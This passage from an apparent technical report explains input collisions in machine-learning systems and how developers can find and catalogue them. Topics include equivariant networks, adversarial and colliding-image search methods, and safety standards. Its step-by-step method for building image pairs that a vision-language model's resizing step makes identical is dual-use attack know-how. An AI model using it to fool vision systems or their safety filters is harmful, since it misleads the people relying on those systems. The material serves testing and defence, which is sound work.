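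Joshi, Bodnar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressive Power of Geometric Graph Neural Networks*, proved this with a geometric version of the WL test. In each round, a node collects its neighbours' colours, the arrows from itself to those neighbours, and everything the neighbours collected before. Two nodes get the same colour only if one collection can be turned or mirrored to match the other. If this test cannot separate two structures, no equivariant message-passing network can. A weaker version, which passes on colours but not arrows, sets the limit on which structures invariant networks can separate.

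In the example, an equivariant network can send an arrow from each end showing which way that end points. After three rounds, a node near the middle has received both arrows and can compare them. Some of the equivariant networks that Joshi and colleagues trained needed more layers than this minimum, perhaps because they compress information from distant nodes into too few numbers.

The local invariant networks also cannot compute a structure's volume or an atom's distance from the centre of mass. If they use only distances and all connected nodes are equally far apart, they are no better than the ordinary WL test at telling structures apart, so they cannot distinguish a regular hexagon from two equilateral triangles. Angles are enough to distinguish that pair, since the corners measure 120 degrees in the hexagon and 60 in the triangles.

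Invariant networks lose their disadvantage if every atom exchanges messages with every other. In *On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that under this condition, and with enough layers, three established designs (DimeNet, GemNet and SphereNet) can be complete. This means some setting of their weights separates any two finite sets of points, unless one can be rotated, shifted, reflected or renumbered to match the other.

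This definition of completeness counts mirror images as the same structure, so DimeNet can be complete even though its close relative DimeNet++ fails every test of handedness. Li and colleagues also describe GeoNGNN-C, a variant of their own model that is complete and separates mirror images.

When all atoms are connected, even a model that uses distances alone fails only on highly symmetric sets of points. Li and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the structures in two standard datasets could cause this failure. But connecting all atoms takes a lot of computation, since a protein with 5,000 atoms has about 12.5 million pairs. Li and colleagues do not establish how well their designs can tell structures apart when a cutoff removes most of the connections.

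### Why a symmetric input forces a symmetric output

Equivariance can make the right answer impossible even when no second input is involved. Suppose that f is equivariant, so f(Tx) = T′f(x), and that the change T leaves a particular input x as it is. Then

f(x) = f(Tx) = T′f(x),

so T′ leaves the output as it is. The output is therefore at least as symmetric as the input. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, credit this observation to a 2021 paper by Tess Smidt and colleagues.

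A controller steers a car from a camera image x. Let f(x) be the steering angle, positive for left and negative for right, and let Mx be the image with left and right swapped. If the controller has built-in mirror symmetry, then f(Mx) = −f(x). Suppose a box stands in the middle of a symmetric road. The image is its own mirror image, so f(x) = −f(x), which gives f(x) = 0. The controller drives straight at the box, although turning 20 degrees to either side would avoid it. More training cannot change this. The controller can still brake, because swapping left and right does not change how hard the car should brake.

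A box slightly off centre causes nearly the same problem. Suppose the steering angle changes by at most 2 degrees for every centimetre the box moves. If the box is d centimetres right of centre, it is 2d centimetres from its mirrored position, so f(x) and f(Mx) differ by at most 4d degrees. The two angles are also opposites, so each is at most 2d degrees from zero. At 5 centimetres, the car steers by at most 10 degrees, which is too little if it needs 20.

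*Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) describes a similar problem for a walking robot that starts in a symmetric pose. A perfectly symmetric controller cannot raise one foot before the other, because it must move both legs the same way. It could jump with both legs, but it would land in another symmetric pose unless something in its surroundings was asymmetric.

### Breaking the symmetry

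Removing the built-in symmetry does not by itself solve the steering problem. Suppose a controller turns right for a box 30 centimetres left of centre and left for a box 30 centimetres right of centre. If its steering changes continuously with the box's position, it steers straight ahead for some position in between. The controller has to choose a side and then steer to that side.

It can do this with an extra input b, which is 1 for passing on the left and −1 for passing on the right. Mirroring the scene now also changes the sign of b, so the symmetry requires f(Mx, −b) = −f(x, b). For the centred box, this becomes f(x, −1) = −f(x, 1), which allows 20 degrees for one choice and −20 for the other.

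The right source for b depends on the task. If traffic rules require cars to pass on the left, the controller lacks information that the developer can supply. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) notes that the gradient of the training loss can indicate what kind of input is missing. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) selects which symmetries a network keeps by adding an input that is the same for every case.

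If both sides are equally good, the system can choose b at random. Xie and Smidt show how to construct a suitable set of extra inputs for any symmetry group. Each run gives one asymmetric answer, but the set of possible answers keeps the original symmetry. Letting the network learn an asymmetry would not work here, because half the training examples would turn left and half right, so the single answer with the lowest squared error would still be straight ahead.

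A network can also output both options, 20 and −20, as a set. Mirroring swaps the two, which leaves the set unchanged, so the symmetry allows this output. Another program must then select one rather than average them.

Finally, the network can output probabilities for turning left and right. The symmetry forces these to be equal for the centred box, but a random draw still selects a side. *Reflex* (2026) proves that a task with symmetric rules and rewards always has an equivariant best policy. If turning is the best response to the centred box, this policy has to choose the side at random. The system should draw once and keep the result until the car has passed the box. If it draws again 20 times a second, the left and right turns will largely cancel out.

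### How to check a system

The developer should first list every change that the model is built to ignore or follow, such as shifts, rotations, reflections and renumbering of atoms. The code is a better guide than the model's name, as the SE(3)-Transformer shows. For a small group, such as the four quarter-turns of an image, the developer can test every member. Nobody can test every rotation in space, but a random sample will reveal most errors. Besides the rotations, the developer needs to test only one reflection, because every other reflection equals that one followed by a rotation.

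Next, the developer applies each change to a set of test inputs and asks an expert whether the correct answer changes.

| Correct answer | Model's output | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The invariance is useful |
| Stays the same | Changes | The model is inconsistent |
| Changes | Stays the same | The model may have a harmful collision |
| Changes | Changes | There is no collision, but the output may still be wrong |

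Reversing the sign of every x coordinate mirrors a molecule. The software must then recompute everything it derives from the coordinates, or the model will receive a mix of features from the original and its mirror image. The test should start from the original file, because steps before the model can also lose handedness, as some tokenizers do with SMILES strings. Some programs rotate each molecule into a standard orientation before the model receives it. If such a program chooses the directions of the three axes independently, it can accidentally mirror some molecules.

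Xie and colleagues ran a mirror test on 283 pairs of structures from 59 molecules that the models had not trained on. The models had to predict which way each molecule rotates polarized light. The two members of a pair always rotate it in opposite directions.

| Model | Pairs where the prediction changed | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ECDFormer | 0% | 50.0% |
| ChiDeK | 78.7% | 57.7% |
| GSF-χ | 78.8% | 73.1% |

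ECDFormer's output never changed under reflection, so it was right about exactly one member of each pair. The other two models' outputs changed equally often, but one model was much more accurate. A changed output therefore rules out a collision for that pair, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the property.

GSF-χ also has an output for the peak directions that is designed to reverse for a molecule's mirror image. It runs its network with both signs of handedness and uses half the difference between the results. If the results are 8 and −2, it uses 5 for the molecule and −5 for its mirror image. This output reversed for every pair, but only 72.8 per cent of its predictions were correct.

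If a model gives the same output for two structures that look different, the developer needs to know whether they really are different. *Universally Invariant Learning in Equivariant GNNs* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes exact tests for this that run in polynomial time, whereas nobody knows a polynomial-time test for ordinary graphs without positions. The paper's definition treats mirror images as the same, so the developer has to compare handedness separately. For models with a cutoff, the test set should include structures that differ only in how two distant parts are turned relative to each other, like the two shapes above.

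For an equivariant model, the developer should also look for inputs that one of the listed changes does not alter, such as an obstacle centred in front of a car or a robot standing with its feet together. If no acceptable output has the same symmetry, the system needs one of the repairs above. The developer should then move the obstacle away from the centre in small steps to each side and record how far it has to move before the car avoids it reliably.

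## Searching for collisions that no proof predicts

The proofs about graph networks and geometric models start from a network's design. But much of what an image model ignores comes from training, so two networks with the same design can ignore different things. To find the collisions that training creates, a developer has to search the trained model. A search can prove that a collision exists by producing the two inputs, but a search that finds none does not rule collisions out.

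### Running a network backwards

The invertible image network that Jacobsen and colleagues built in 2018 makes such a search easy, because it can also run backwards. Their method, metameric sampling, combines the 1,000 class scores of one image with the numbers that the classifier ignores in another:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its class scores.
2. Run image B through the network and keep the numbers that the classifier ignores.
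3. Join the two lists and run the network backwards to produce a new image.

The new image looks like B but has exactly A's class scores. The network was about as accurate as the widely used ResNet-18. Its error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 29.5 per cent, compared with 30.4 per cent for ResNet-18.

Ordinary networks cannot run backwards, so Jacobsen and colleagues also tried a version that starts from one image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to bring its scores closer to another image's. This version produced the same kind of failure in ResNet-152, a larger network, although the scores matched only approximately.

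They trace the problem partly to the usual training loss, which rewards correct labels but does not require a network to use everything in an image that bears on the label. For example, if every cow in the training images stood on grass, a network could do well by detecting grass.

### When robustness training hides real changes

Developers often defend a classifier against adversarial examples by training it to give the same answer when each pixel changes by up to ε. This assumes that such changes never alter the right answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) showed that this assumption can fail on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

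A simple example is a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with the threshold at half brightness. Most small changes to an image then have no effect. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes just below the threshold, those strokes turn black, and the network receives the same image for both digits.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for less obvious cases with a method that does not use the model at all:

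1. Take a test image, such as an 8.
2. Slightly rotate, shift and resize the training images of other digits, and find the one closest to the 8.
3. Change the 8 towards that image, within a fixed limit.
4. Show the result to people. If at least 70 per cent agree on a new digit, the right answer has changed.

Forty people judged the images. When the method changed an average of about 26 pixels per image, the digit changed in 55 of 100 images. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the digit changed in 37 of 100. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand under the same limit, and 88 per cent of these edits changed the digit, so the automatic search had missed many possible changes.

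On the images whose digit had changed, an undefended network agreed with people 80 per cent of the time for the few-pixel changes and 51 per cent for the changes of up to 0.4. Binary-ABS, a model designed to be robust, agreed with people 47 and 8 per cent of the time, respectively.

Another model provably classifies at least 87 per cent of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 to each pixel. It gave the original label for 96 per cent of the 100 automatically changed images, but agreed with people on only 63 per cent of them and on 12 per cent of the images edited by hand. The proof is valid, but it assumes the original label is still correct even when people now see a different digit.

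The underlying problem is that pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. Suppose that changing a certain 3 into a 5 takes a change of size 10, while shifting the 3 slightly to the left takes a change of size 30. A model that ignores all changes up to size 30 handles the shifted 3 correctly but calls the 5 a 3, while one that ignores only changes below 10 may get the shifted 3 wrong. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task.

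They also trained models with increasing values of ε. Models trained with a larger ε missed real changes more often. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but models trained with a large ε still did worse than an undefended one. These experiments used MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. Robustness training for photographs usually allows much smaller changes, so the effect there may be weaker.

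Robustness training can also have the opposite effect on a network's internal states. In 2023, Feather and colleagues generated images that produced internal states matching those of a real image at a chosen layer. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), images generated from deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them barely better than chance. Of the remedies Feather and colleagues tried, robustness training improved recognition the most. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) likewise found that such images remained recognizable for a robust ResNet-50 but not for standard networks.

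The results are compatible because Feather and colleagues allowed changes of any size and matched internal states, while Tramèr and colleagues limited the size of the change and compared final answers. A developer who adds robustness training should therefore run both kinds of test.

### Building colliding images directly

Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, looked for collisions caused by ReLUs, common network units that compute max(0, z). Suppose three units in a layer compute z = 2, −1 and −3 for a target image. The units output 2, 0 and 0. Any other image gives the same output if its first value is 2 and the other two are zero or negative.

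These conditions can leave the input free to change in many directions. In one of their networks, the first layer has 256 units and reads 784 pixels. Even if every unit is active, matching the target imposes only 256 equations, so the input can change in at least 528 independent directions without affecting the layer. Training on more data can change which images collide but cannot remove this freedom.

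Li and colleagues find images that collide with a target by adjusting the pixels of any starting image. They make the units that are active for the target take the same values as they do for the target. Among the units that are inactive for the target, they make one as negative as possible and keep the others near zero. Choosing a different inactive unit each time gives several images at the edges of the colliding region, and mixtures of these images should also collide.

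They tested this on MNIST with 2,000 random mixtures from each of two regions. One region started from an image that was clearly not a 7, but the network classified every mixture as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0. On ImageNet, the network VGG-16 also assigned all 2,000 mixtures from each region to the target's class, with a confidence of at least 0.96.

The mixtures in a region looked similar to people, so Li and colleagues repeated the search using only patches of real photographs, which produced more visible differences. The model still labeled every image in one set, made from a picture of a church, as "cleaver", but its average confidence fell to 0.80, from 0.999 for the real cleaver. The method makes the internal states similar, but only a direct comparison can show whether they are equal.

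### Following a path of equal confidence

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, asked how far an image can change while a classifier remains equally confident in its answer. Their method, Level Set Traversal, starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a terrier:

1. Compute the difference d between the target and the current image.
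2. Compute the gradient g, the direction in which changing the pixels reduces the confidence in "goose" fastest.
3. Remove the part of d that points along g, and take a step in the remaining direction, d − (d·g/‖g‖²)g.
4. Take a small step against g to make up for any lost confidence.
5. Repeat until the image is close to the target, or stop if the confidence has fallen too far.

For example, if d = (3, 4) and g = (0, 2), the third step leaves the direction (3, 0). A small step at a right angle to the gradient barely changes the confidence.

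Balasubramanian and colleagues applied this to about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. For a standard ResNet-50, the final images differed from the targets by about 0.008 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 of the 255 levels in an ordinary image file. People would see a terrier, but the network still classified the image as "goose". Its confidence averaged 0.96 along the straight lines from the source images to the final ones.

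An ordinary adversarial attack can also make a network classify a terrier as a goose. But when Balasubramanian and colleagues drew a straight line from such an image to a photo of a real goose, the network's confidence in "goose" dropped to almost zero along the way. Unlike the ordinary attack, their own method shows that the goose region is connected and extends close to images of many other classes.

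They also measured confidence across triangles with corners at a source image and two of the final images. Robustness training raised average confidence from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a transformer. A developer therefore cannot assume that robustness training will affect different designs in the same way.

The method tracks the confidence in one class, so the network's other scores and internal states may change along the path. It reveals a failure to respond to a visible change but does not prove an exact collision. If it gets stuck, another path may still exist.

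### Images that an encoder represents alike

Most vision-language models, which answer questions about images, pass an image through an encoder before the language model receives it. Many use the same encoder or closely related ones, so a blind spot in one encoder can affect many products.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced a method that finds such blind spots by searching for pairs of images that one encoder, CLIP, represents alike but another, DINOv2, represents differently. People then inspect each pair and write a question about the difference, and a model scores only if it answers correctly for both images. All the models tested, including GPT-4V, struggled. The method cannot find pairs that both encoders represent alike.

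*Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports that two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP encoder scored 12.59 and 17.78 per cent on 135 pairs from this benchmark, or 17 and 24 pairs correct. Guessing between two options for each image would give 25 per cent. But the pairs were selected because CLIP represents them alike, so these scores do not show how often CLIP fails on ordinary images. Each of the nine categories has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a category's score by 6.67 points.

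Models can also make errors on inputs whose representations are similar but not identical. *SafetyPairs* (2025) created pairs of images that differ only in a feature that makes one of them unsafe. A safety filter based on the model LLaVA 1.5 made mistakes more often on pairs that the model's encoder represented more similarly.

A model can also fail when its encoder registers a difference. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of an image that a question was about and tested six models on three benchmarks. The next-token probabilities hardly changed in 40 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

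Zhang then took 83 cases in which one of the models had hardly reacted, and trained a simple classifier on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clear ones. The classifiers were right 72 to 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, but the models' most likely answer changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of cases. A collision in the encoder therefore cannot explain most of these failures. But detecting blur is easier than answering the question, so the result does not prove that the encoder still contained the answer.

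Other recent tests cover stronger models but reveal less about why the models fail. *VDiff-Bench* (September 2026) reports that even the strongest closed models failed to spot the differences between two similar pictures like those in children's playbooks. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (July 2026) found that closed models could score about 10 per cent higher than open ones on tasks that people find easy, but that some tasks were hard for every model tested.

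Outside researchers usually cannot inspect the internal states of closed models. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) uses pairs of images that CLIP represents very similarly but that people can reliably tell apart. It leaves out closed models because they do not support the mechanism its experiments require. The failures of the strongest models may therefore come from either collisions or information the models hold but do not use.

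### Exact collisions in image resizing

Similar representations do not prove a collision, so Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, looked for exact collisions in the step that shrinks an image before the encoder receives it. Common resizing software computes each new pixel as a sum of old pixels multiplied by whole numbers, and then rounds. Their method uses this as follows:

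1. Write the resizing step as a matrix K of whole numbers.
2. Search for a pattern v of whole-number brightness changes, none larger than 255, for which Kv = 0.
3. Add multiples of v to an image to draw a mark that changes the right answer to a question.
4. Run both images through the real software and compare checksums of everything it passes on.

A common method of halving an image's width cancels out the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1. Changing four neighbouring columns of pixels by 10, −30, 30 and −10 therefore leaves the smaller image unchanged. In one pair of images, the first contains three marks and the second contains two, but the model receives identical data for both.

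All 45 pairs built for three vision-language models collided exactly, while none of the 147 control pairs did. Asking a model to look again or reason for longer cannot help it tell a colliding pair apart, but giving it an enlarged section of the original image might.

Cakiroglu and colleagues also examined 20 resizing configurations. Their method produced collisions in 17, all of which shrink images by a whole-number factor such as 2 or 3. They proved that the method cannot work for the other three. At a factor of 1.5, for example, the smallest suitable pattern needs brightness changes of more than 5 billion. Their proof does not rule out collisions caused by the final rounding.

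Natural photographs rarely have the required size. When Cakiroglu and colleagues resized 200 benchmark images to fit, they could build exact pairs for 48, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight. But an attacker can choose an image's size, so the rarity of such pairs in ordinary use offers little protection.

### Why a complete search is out of reach

In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) studied how hard it is to decide, given the weights of a single ReLU layer, whether different inputs always produce different outputs. They proved that this problem is coNP-complete.

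If a layer has a collision, there is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. But no known method can always confirm quickly that a layer has no collision. Such a method would prove that P = NP, so thousands of other hard problems could also be solved quickly.

Checking a ReLU layer for collisions is hard because a layer with m units can have up to 2^m combinations of active units. A layer with the single unit max(0, x) gives 0 for both −1 and −2. Adding the unit max(0, −x) removes the collision, because one unit now measures positive inputs and the other measures negative ones. A layer has no collisions (is injective) exactly when the active units determine the whole input in every combination that can occur.

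The proof turns a hard problem about graphs into a question about a layer. It starts with a graph whose nodes are connected by arrows and gives each node i a number x_i. One of these numbers is fixed at 0, and the others are the layer's inputs. Each arrow from node i to node j becomes a unit that computes max(0, x_i − x_j), so the unit is active only if x_i is greater than x_j.

Suppose that all the numbers are different. The arrows of the inactive units then cannot form a loop, because the numbers rise along each arrow. If the arrows of the active units connect all the nodes, their outputs determine every number, starting from the node fixed at 0. If they leave the nodes in separate groups, adding a small amount to every number in a group that doesn't contain the fixed node changes no output. The layer therefore has a collision exactly when deleting some set of arrows that contains no loop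 splits the graph. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard.

The two small layers above illustrate this. Two nodes with one arrow between them give the unit max(0, x). Deleting the arrow splits the graph, so the layer has a collision. With arrows in both directions, the layer also has the unit max(0, −x). Splitting the graph now requires deleting both arrows, but they form a loop, so there is no collision.

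Froese and colleagues also give an algorithm that examines at most about (d + 1)^d cases for a layer with d inputs. That is 7,776 cases for five inputs, but a number with 2,270 digits for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

These results describe the worst case, and many real layers are easy to judge. For example, any layer with fewer units than inputs must have collisions. The results also cover all real-valued inputs, including ones that no camera could produce, and they do not show whether a collision matters. A whole network is harder to judge than a single layer, because a later layer only has to separate the values that earlier layers can produce.

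A developer can still search part of the space. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a search that starts from a real input and moves to neighbouring regions by switching one unit on or off at a time. The search concentrates on regions the system is likely to reach and leaves the others unexamined.

### How to run a search

The developer should start from the distinctions the model needs to make. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that merging inputs leaves the lowest possible average loss unchanged exactly when one action is best for almost all the inputs in each merged group.

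The next step is to build minimal pairs. For a system that reads photographs of medicine labels, one image could show "5 mg" and the other "50 mg", with the same bottle, lighting and camera angle. People should confirm that the difference is visible and changes the right answer. Experts should edit some of the pairs by hand, since hand editing succeeded on 88 per cent of the MNIST images and the automatic search succeeded on 37 per cent under the same limit.

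The developer then runs the system on both images several times and compares the outputs. If the system reliably gives the right answer for each, the pair does not collide. If it treats them alike, the developer should compare the two images' data after resizing, after the encoder and at later layers to find the first stage, if any, where the data are identical.

If the data still differ, a simple classifier trained on the internal states can help tell whether they still contain the relevant fact, but the classifier needs testing too. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the classifier that Cakiroglu and colleagues used scored 0.9999 when the fact had survived resizing, 0.52 when they assigned the labels at random, and exactly 0.5 on their colliding pairs. Without the first result, a low score could just mean the classifier was too weak.

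If the developer has the model's weights, the next step is to search around the pairs that came closest to failing. A program can adjust one image in a pair to bring the model's internal states for it closer to those for the other, while people check that the two images still need different answers. The developer should also test the search by adding a known collision, for example by making the software shrink the images until "5 mg" and "50 mg" look the same, and checking that the search finds it.

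A search that finds no collisions does not prove that none exist. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs contain no collision, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 pairs of that kind collide. This bound does not apply to other kinds of pairs or to pairs chosen by an attacker who looks for the exceptions. The pairs that Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed would almost never turn up in a random sample.

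The developer should therefore report the search effort along with the result: how many pairs they tested and how they chose them, which search methods they used and for how long, how close two results had to be to count as equal, and whether the search found the collision added as a test. They should also report the exact version of the model and its image software, because changing the resizing factor from 2 to 1.5 can remove one set of collisions and leave others that nobody has looked for.

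## Recording collisions in a safety specification

A safety specification sets out what a system must do and what it must never do. One part, the collision catalogue, lists the system's known collisions, the required distinctions each one breaks, and what the developer does about it. A developer can write much of the catalogue before training begins. The catalogue can be complete for some stages, but for a large trained network it can only list the collisions found so far.

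### What a developer can list in advance

The right way to record a collision depends on the stage where it happens.

| Stage | Method | What the catalogue contains |
|---|---|---|
| Character normalization | List | The groups of characters and combinations that become identical |
| Tokenizer | Rule or proof | "Any two symbols outside the vocabulary", or a proof that no two texts collide |
| Truncation | Rule | Any two histories with the same last n tokens |
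| Message-passing graph network | Rule | Any two graphs that the WL test cannot separate |
| Geometric model that receives only distances and angles | Rule | Any structure and its mirror image |
| Text extraction from files | Test of each pair | Results for pairs of original files |
| Language model layers | Test of each pair | Distances between internal states at the deployed precision |
| Compaction | Sampling | How often summaries lose an instruction |
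| Trained image encoder | Sampling and search | The pairs tested, how people chose them and what the search found |

If a stage gives the same result every time, testing a pair of inputs settles whether they collide. Compaction summaries vary between runs, so testing can only estimate how often an instruction disappears. An image encoder usually gives repeatable results, but there are too many possible images to test more than a sample.

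### Why a rule often works better than a list

Bamberger's method turns eleven copies of a nine-node graph into at least 3.6 million graphs that all collide with one another. They form about 6.6 trillion colliding pairs, too many to list usefully. The one-line rule "graphs with the same final colour counts" covers all of them, and a program can also apply it to new graphs.

A program can use such a rule most easily as a key, a function k for which

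k(x) = k(x′) implies f(x) = f(x′),

where f is the system. For a tokenizer with NFKC, the key is the normalized text. For truncation it is the last n tokens, and for a graph network it is the colour counts. While the system runs, a program can compute the key of each input and compare it with the keys of known harmful groups. If a new schedule has the same key as one that needs a different answer, the program can send it to an ordinary solver.

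A key may miss some collisions, because a trained graph network can be weaker than the WL test.

Most rules also cover many harmless pairs. NFKC merges plain letters with circled letters, and most tasks should treat the two alike. An entry therefore needs a second rule that describes the distinction the task requires, such as "protocols that differ only in whether a digit is superscript". The harmful pairs are those that satisfy both rules. If the system's task changes, the developer can keep the first rule and rewrite the second.

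### Six worked entries

An entry has seven fields, shown as rows in the tables below. The example pair should consist of original files, so that anyone can repeat the test. The version field should identify every part of the system that could create or remove the collision. The examples describe real collisions in imaginary systems.

| Field | Laboratory assistant | Email agent | Drug-screening model |
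|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Normalization | Truncation | Input features |
| Rule | Texts that NFKC makes identical | Histories with the same last n tokens | A molecule and its mirror image |
| Example pair | "10⁵ cells"; "105 cells" | "Ask before deleting anything"; "no need to ask before deleting anything", each followed by the same 2,000 emails | Dextromethorphan; levomethorphan |
| Required distinction | How many cells the robot dispenses | Whether the agent may delete without asking | Whether the drug acts as an opioid |
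| Error floor or cost | At least one quantity wrong, by a factor of up to about 950 | Lost emails or needless questions | 50% errors if the two forms are equally common |
| Response | Rewrite exponents as "10^5" before normalization | Add the user's rules back after every cut, and delete only when the user presses a button | Add signed torsion angles; until then, reject chiral molecules |
| Version tested | PDF reader, tokenizer settings | Truncation program, value of n | Program that computes the features |

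| Field | Radio channel planner | Image reader | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Message passing | Image resizing | Input to the whole system |
| Rule | Graphs that the WL test cannot separate | Images that differ only by a pattern that resizing cancels out | The same text from people with different purposes |
| Example pair | A ring of six transmitters; two triangles | A picture with three marks; one with two | A locked-out resident; a burglar |
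| Required distinction | Whether two channels are enough | The number of marks | Whether to explain how to open the lock |
| Error floor or cost | 50% errors if the two are equally common | Near zero for ordinary photographs, high if an attacker chooses the image | 9,900 units per 10,000 requests if the chatbot can only answer or refuse |
| Response | Let an ordinary solver decide | Also send enlarged sections of the original image | Tell everyone how to find a licensed locksmith |
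| Version tested | Graph-building program, node features, network design | Resizing software, image sizes | Date of the estimate of how many users are burglars |

None of these six collisions depends on the trained weights, so retraining cannot remove them. An entry for a learned invariance would also have to identify the exact weights. For example, an image encoder might represent "5 mg" and "50 mg" on a medicine label almost identically before an update and quite differently after it.

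### Choosing a response

*Keeping the invariance* is right when the colliding inputs need the same treatment. The collision is still worth recording, because the system's use may change. A laboratory might first use a model to file protocols by topic and later connect it to a pipetting robot.

*Repairing the design* can remove the collision for every input, including untested ones. It can also remove a useful invariance. A tokenizer without NFKC can keep "10⁵" and "105" apart, but in tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, models with such tokenizers lost far more accuracy on styled characters.

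*Adding an input* works when the missing fact is available from another source and the sender cannot fake it, as with a verified home address in the lock example. The original model can stay largely unchanged, but someone has to maintain the new source.

*Checking upstream* means running ordinary software on the input before the difference disappears. Suppose a laboratory processes 10,000 protocols, of which 300 contain an exponent and 2,000 contain an ordinary number that could be mistaken for a normalized exponent. After normalization, the system cannot tell the two groups apart. A program that reads the original text can find the 300 protocols with exponents and send only those to a person.

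*Refusing the whole group* would mean rejecting all 2,300 protocols. This makes sense when a single wrong answer is worse than many refusals and the system has no way to tell the protocols apart.

*Restricting the use* keeps the harmful pairs out of the system, for example by accepting only molecules without handedness. Software should enforce the restriction, because users may not read the manual. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that checking whether an input is within a system's limits can be fairly simple for tables of data but much harder for images and language. A collision rule can make the check easier, because ordinary software can usually determine whether a molecule has handedness, whereas "unusual molecule" has no clear definition to check against.

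A backup model is a poor response to a collision if it has the same collision. Two models that each fail independently on 1 per cent of inputs both fail on only 0.01 per cent. If all the failures come from a tokenizer they share, both models may fail on the same 1 per cent. EASA advises developers who duplicate a function for reliability to check that the two parts' errors are uncorrelated.

### Road vehicle standards

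Existing safety frameworks use broader terms than "collision", so a developer has to work out where a collision fits. The road vehicle standard *ISO 21448* (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. Collisions fit well here, because a system with a collision may be working exactly as its developers built it.

ISO defines a performance insufficiency as a "limitation of the technical capability contributing to a hazardous behaviour" when certain conditions trigger it. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. If the sign and a vehicle produce identical data at some stage, the input collision is a performance insufficiency. If the developers never required the system to distinguish them, ISO calls this an "insufficiency of specification" and gives the example of a specification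 that leaves out an uncommon road sign.

The standard has separate chapters on known and unknown scenarios, so it covers hazardous collisions that nobody has found yet. But it excludes cybersecurity threats, and its definition of misuse leaves out actions intended to cause harm. If an attacker could exploit a collision, the developer must also address it under a security standard such as ISO/SAE 21434.

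ISO (2024) extended this approach to AI in *ISO/PAS 8800*, which includes sections on defining the input space and on retraining. Because AI applications vary so much and the technology changes quickly, the document offers principles, rather than detailed requirements for every case, to help each project build its own safety argument. A collision catalogue could serve as evidence in that argument. Both documents are in their first editions, and ISO has listed *ISO/PAS 8800* for revision since February 2026.

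### Aviation guidance

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks developers to "evaluate possible failure modes and associated detection means". A collision belongs in this evaluation if the developer recognizes it as a failure mode. EASA also suggests identifying the conditions under which a model makes unusually large errors. This can reveal a collision, but only if the test data include the inputs that the model gets wrong.

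Another part of the guidance could lead a developer to misclassify collisions. It calls for a list of the sources of uncertainty, divided into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or wrong labels, and some of it will always remain.

An architectural collision fits neither description. More data cannot remove it, and it can occur even if every label is correct. But during training, two colliding inputs with different correct labels look just like one input with noisy labels. A developer might therefore record the collision as noise and accept it as unavoidable, although changing the design would remove it.

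The guidance is still developing. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists a proposed new issue of the guidance from June 2026 and proposed specifications for trustworthy AI from November 2025. EASA also suggests questions authorities could ask applicants, including "What should the system not be used for?" A catalogue would help an applicant answer this question. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) have been writing guidelines for machine learning in aircraft systems, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, which they aimed to publish in June 2026.

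### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and medical devices. In the European Commission's online text, Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". This requirement may not capture a rare collision with serious effects, because a system with such a collision can still have high average accuracy. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which seems to cover an attacker who deliberately sends one member of a colliding pair.

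The duty to disclose limitations fits collisions better. *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to include "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact on" the expected accuracy. A separate clause covers any "known or foreseeable" circumstance that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A collision that follows from a model's design is arguably foreseeable even if nobody has tested for it. That is harder to argue for an undiscovered blind spot that a network picked up in training.

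The full catalogue would fit naturally in the technical documentation that *Annex IV* requires. That documentation must describe the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the system's limitations, the versions of relevant software and the changes made over the system's lifetime.

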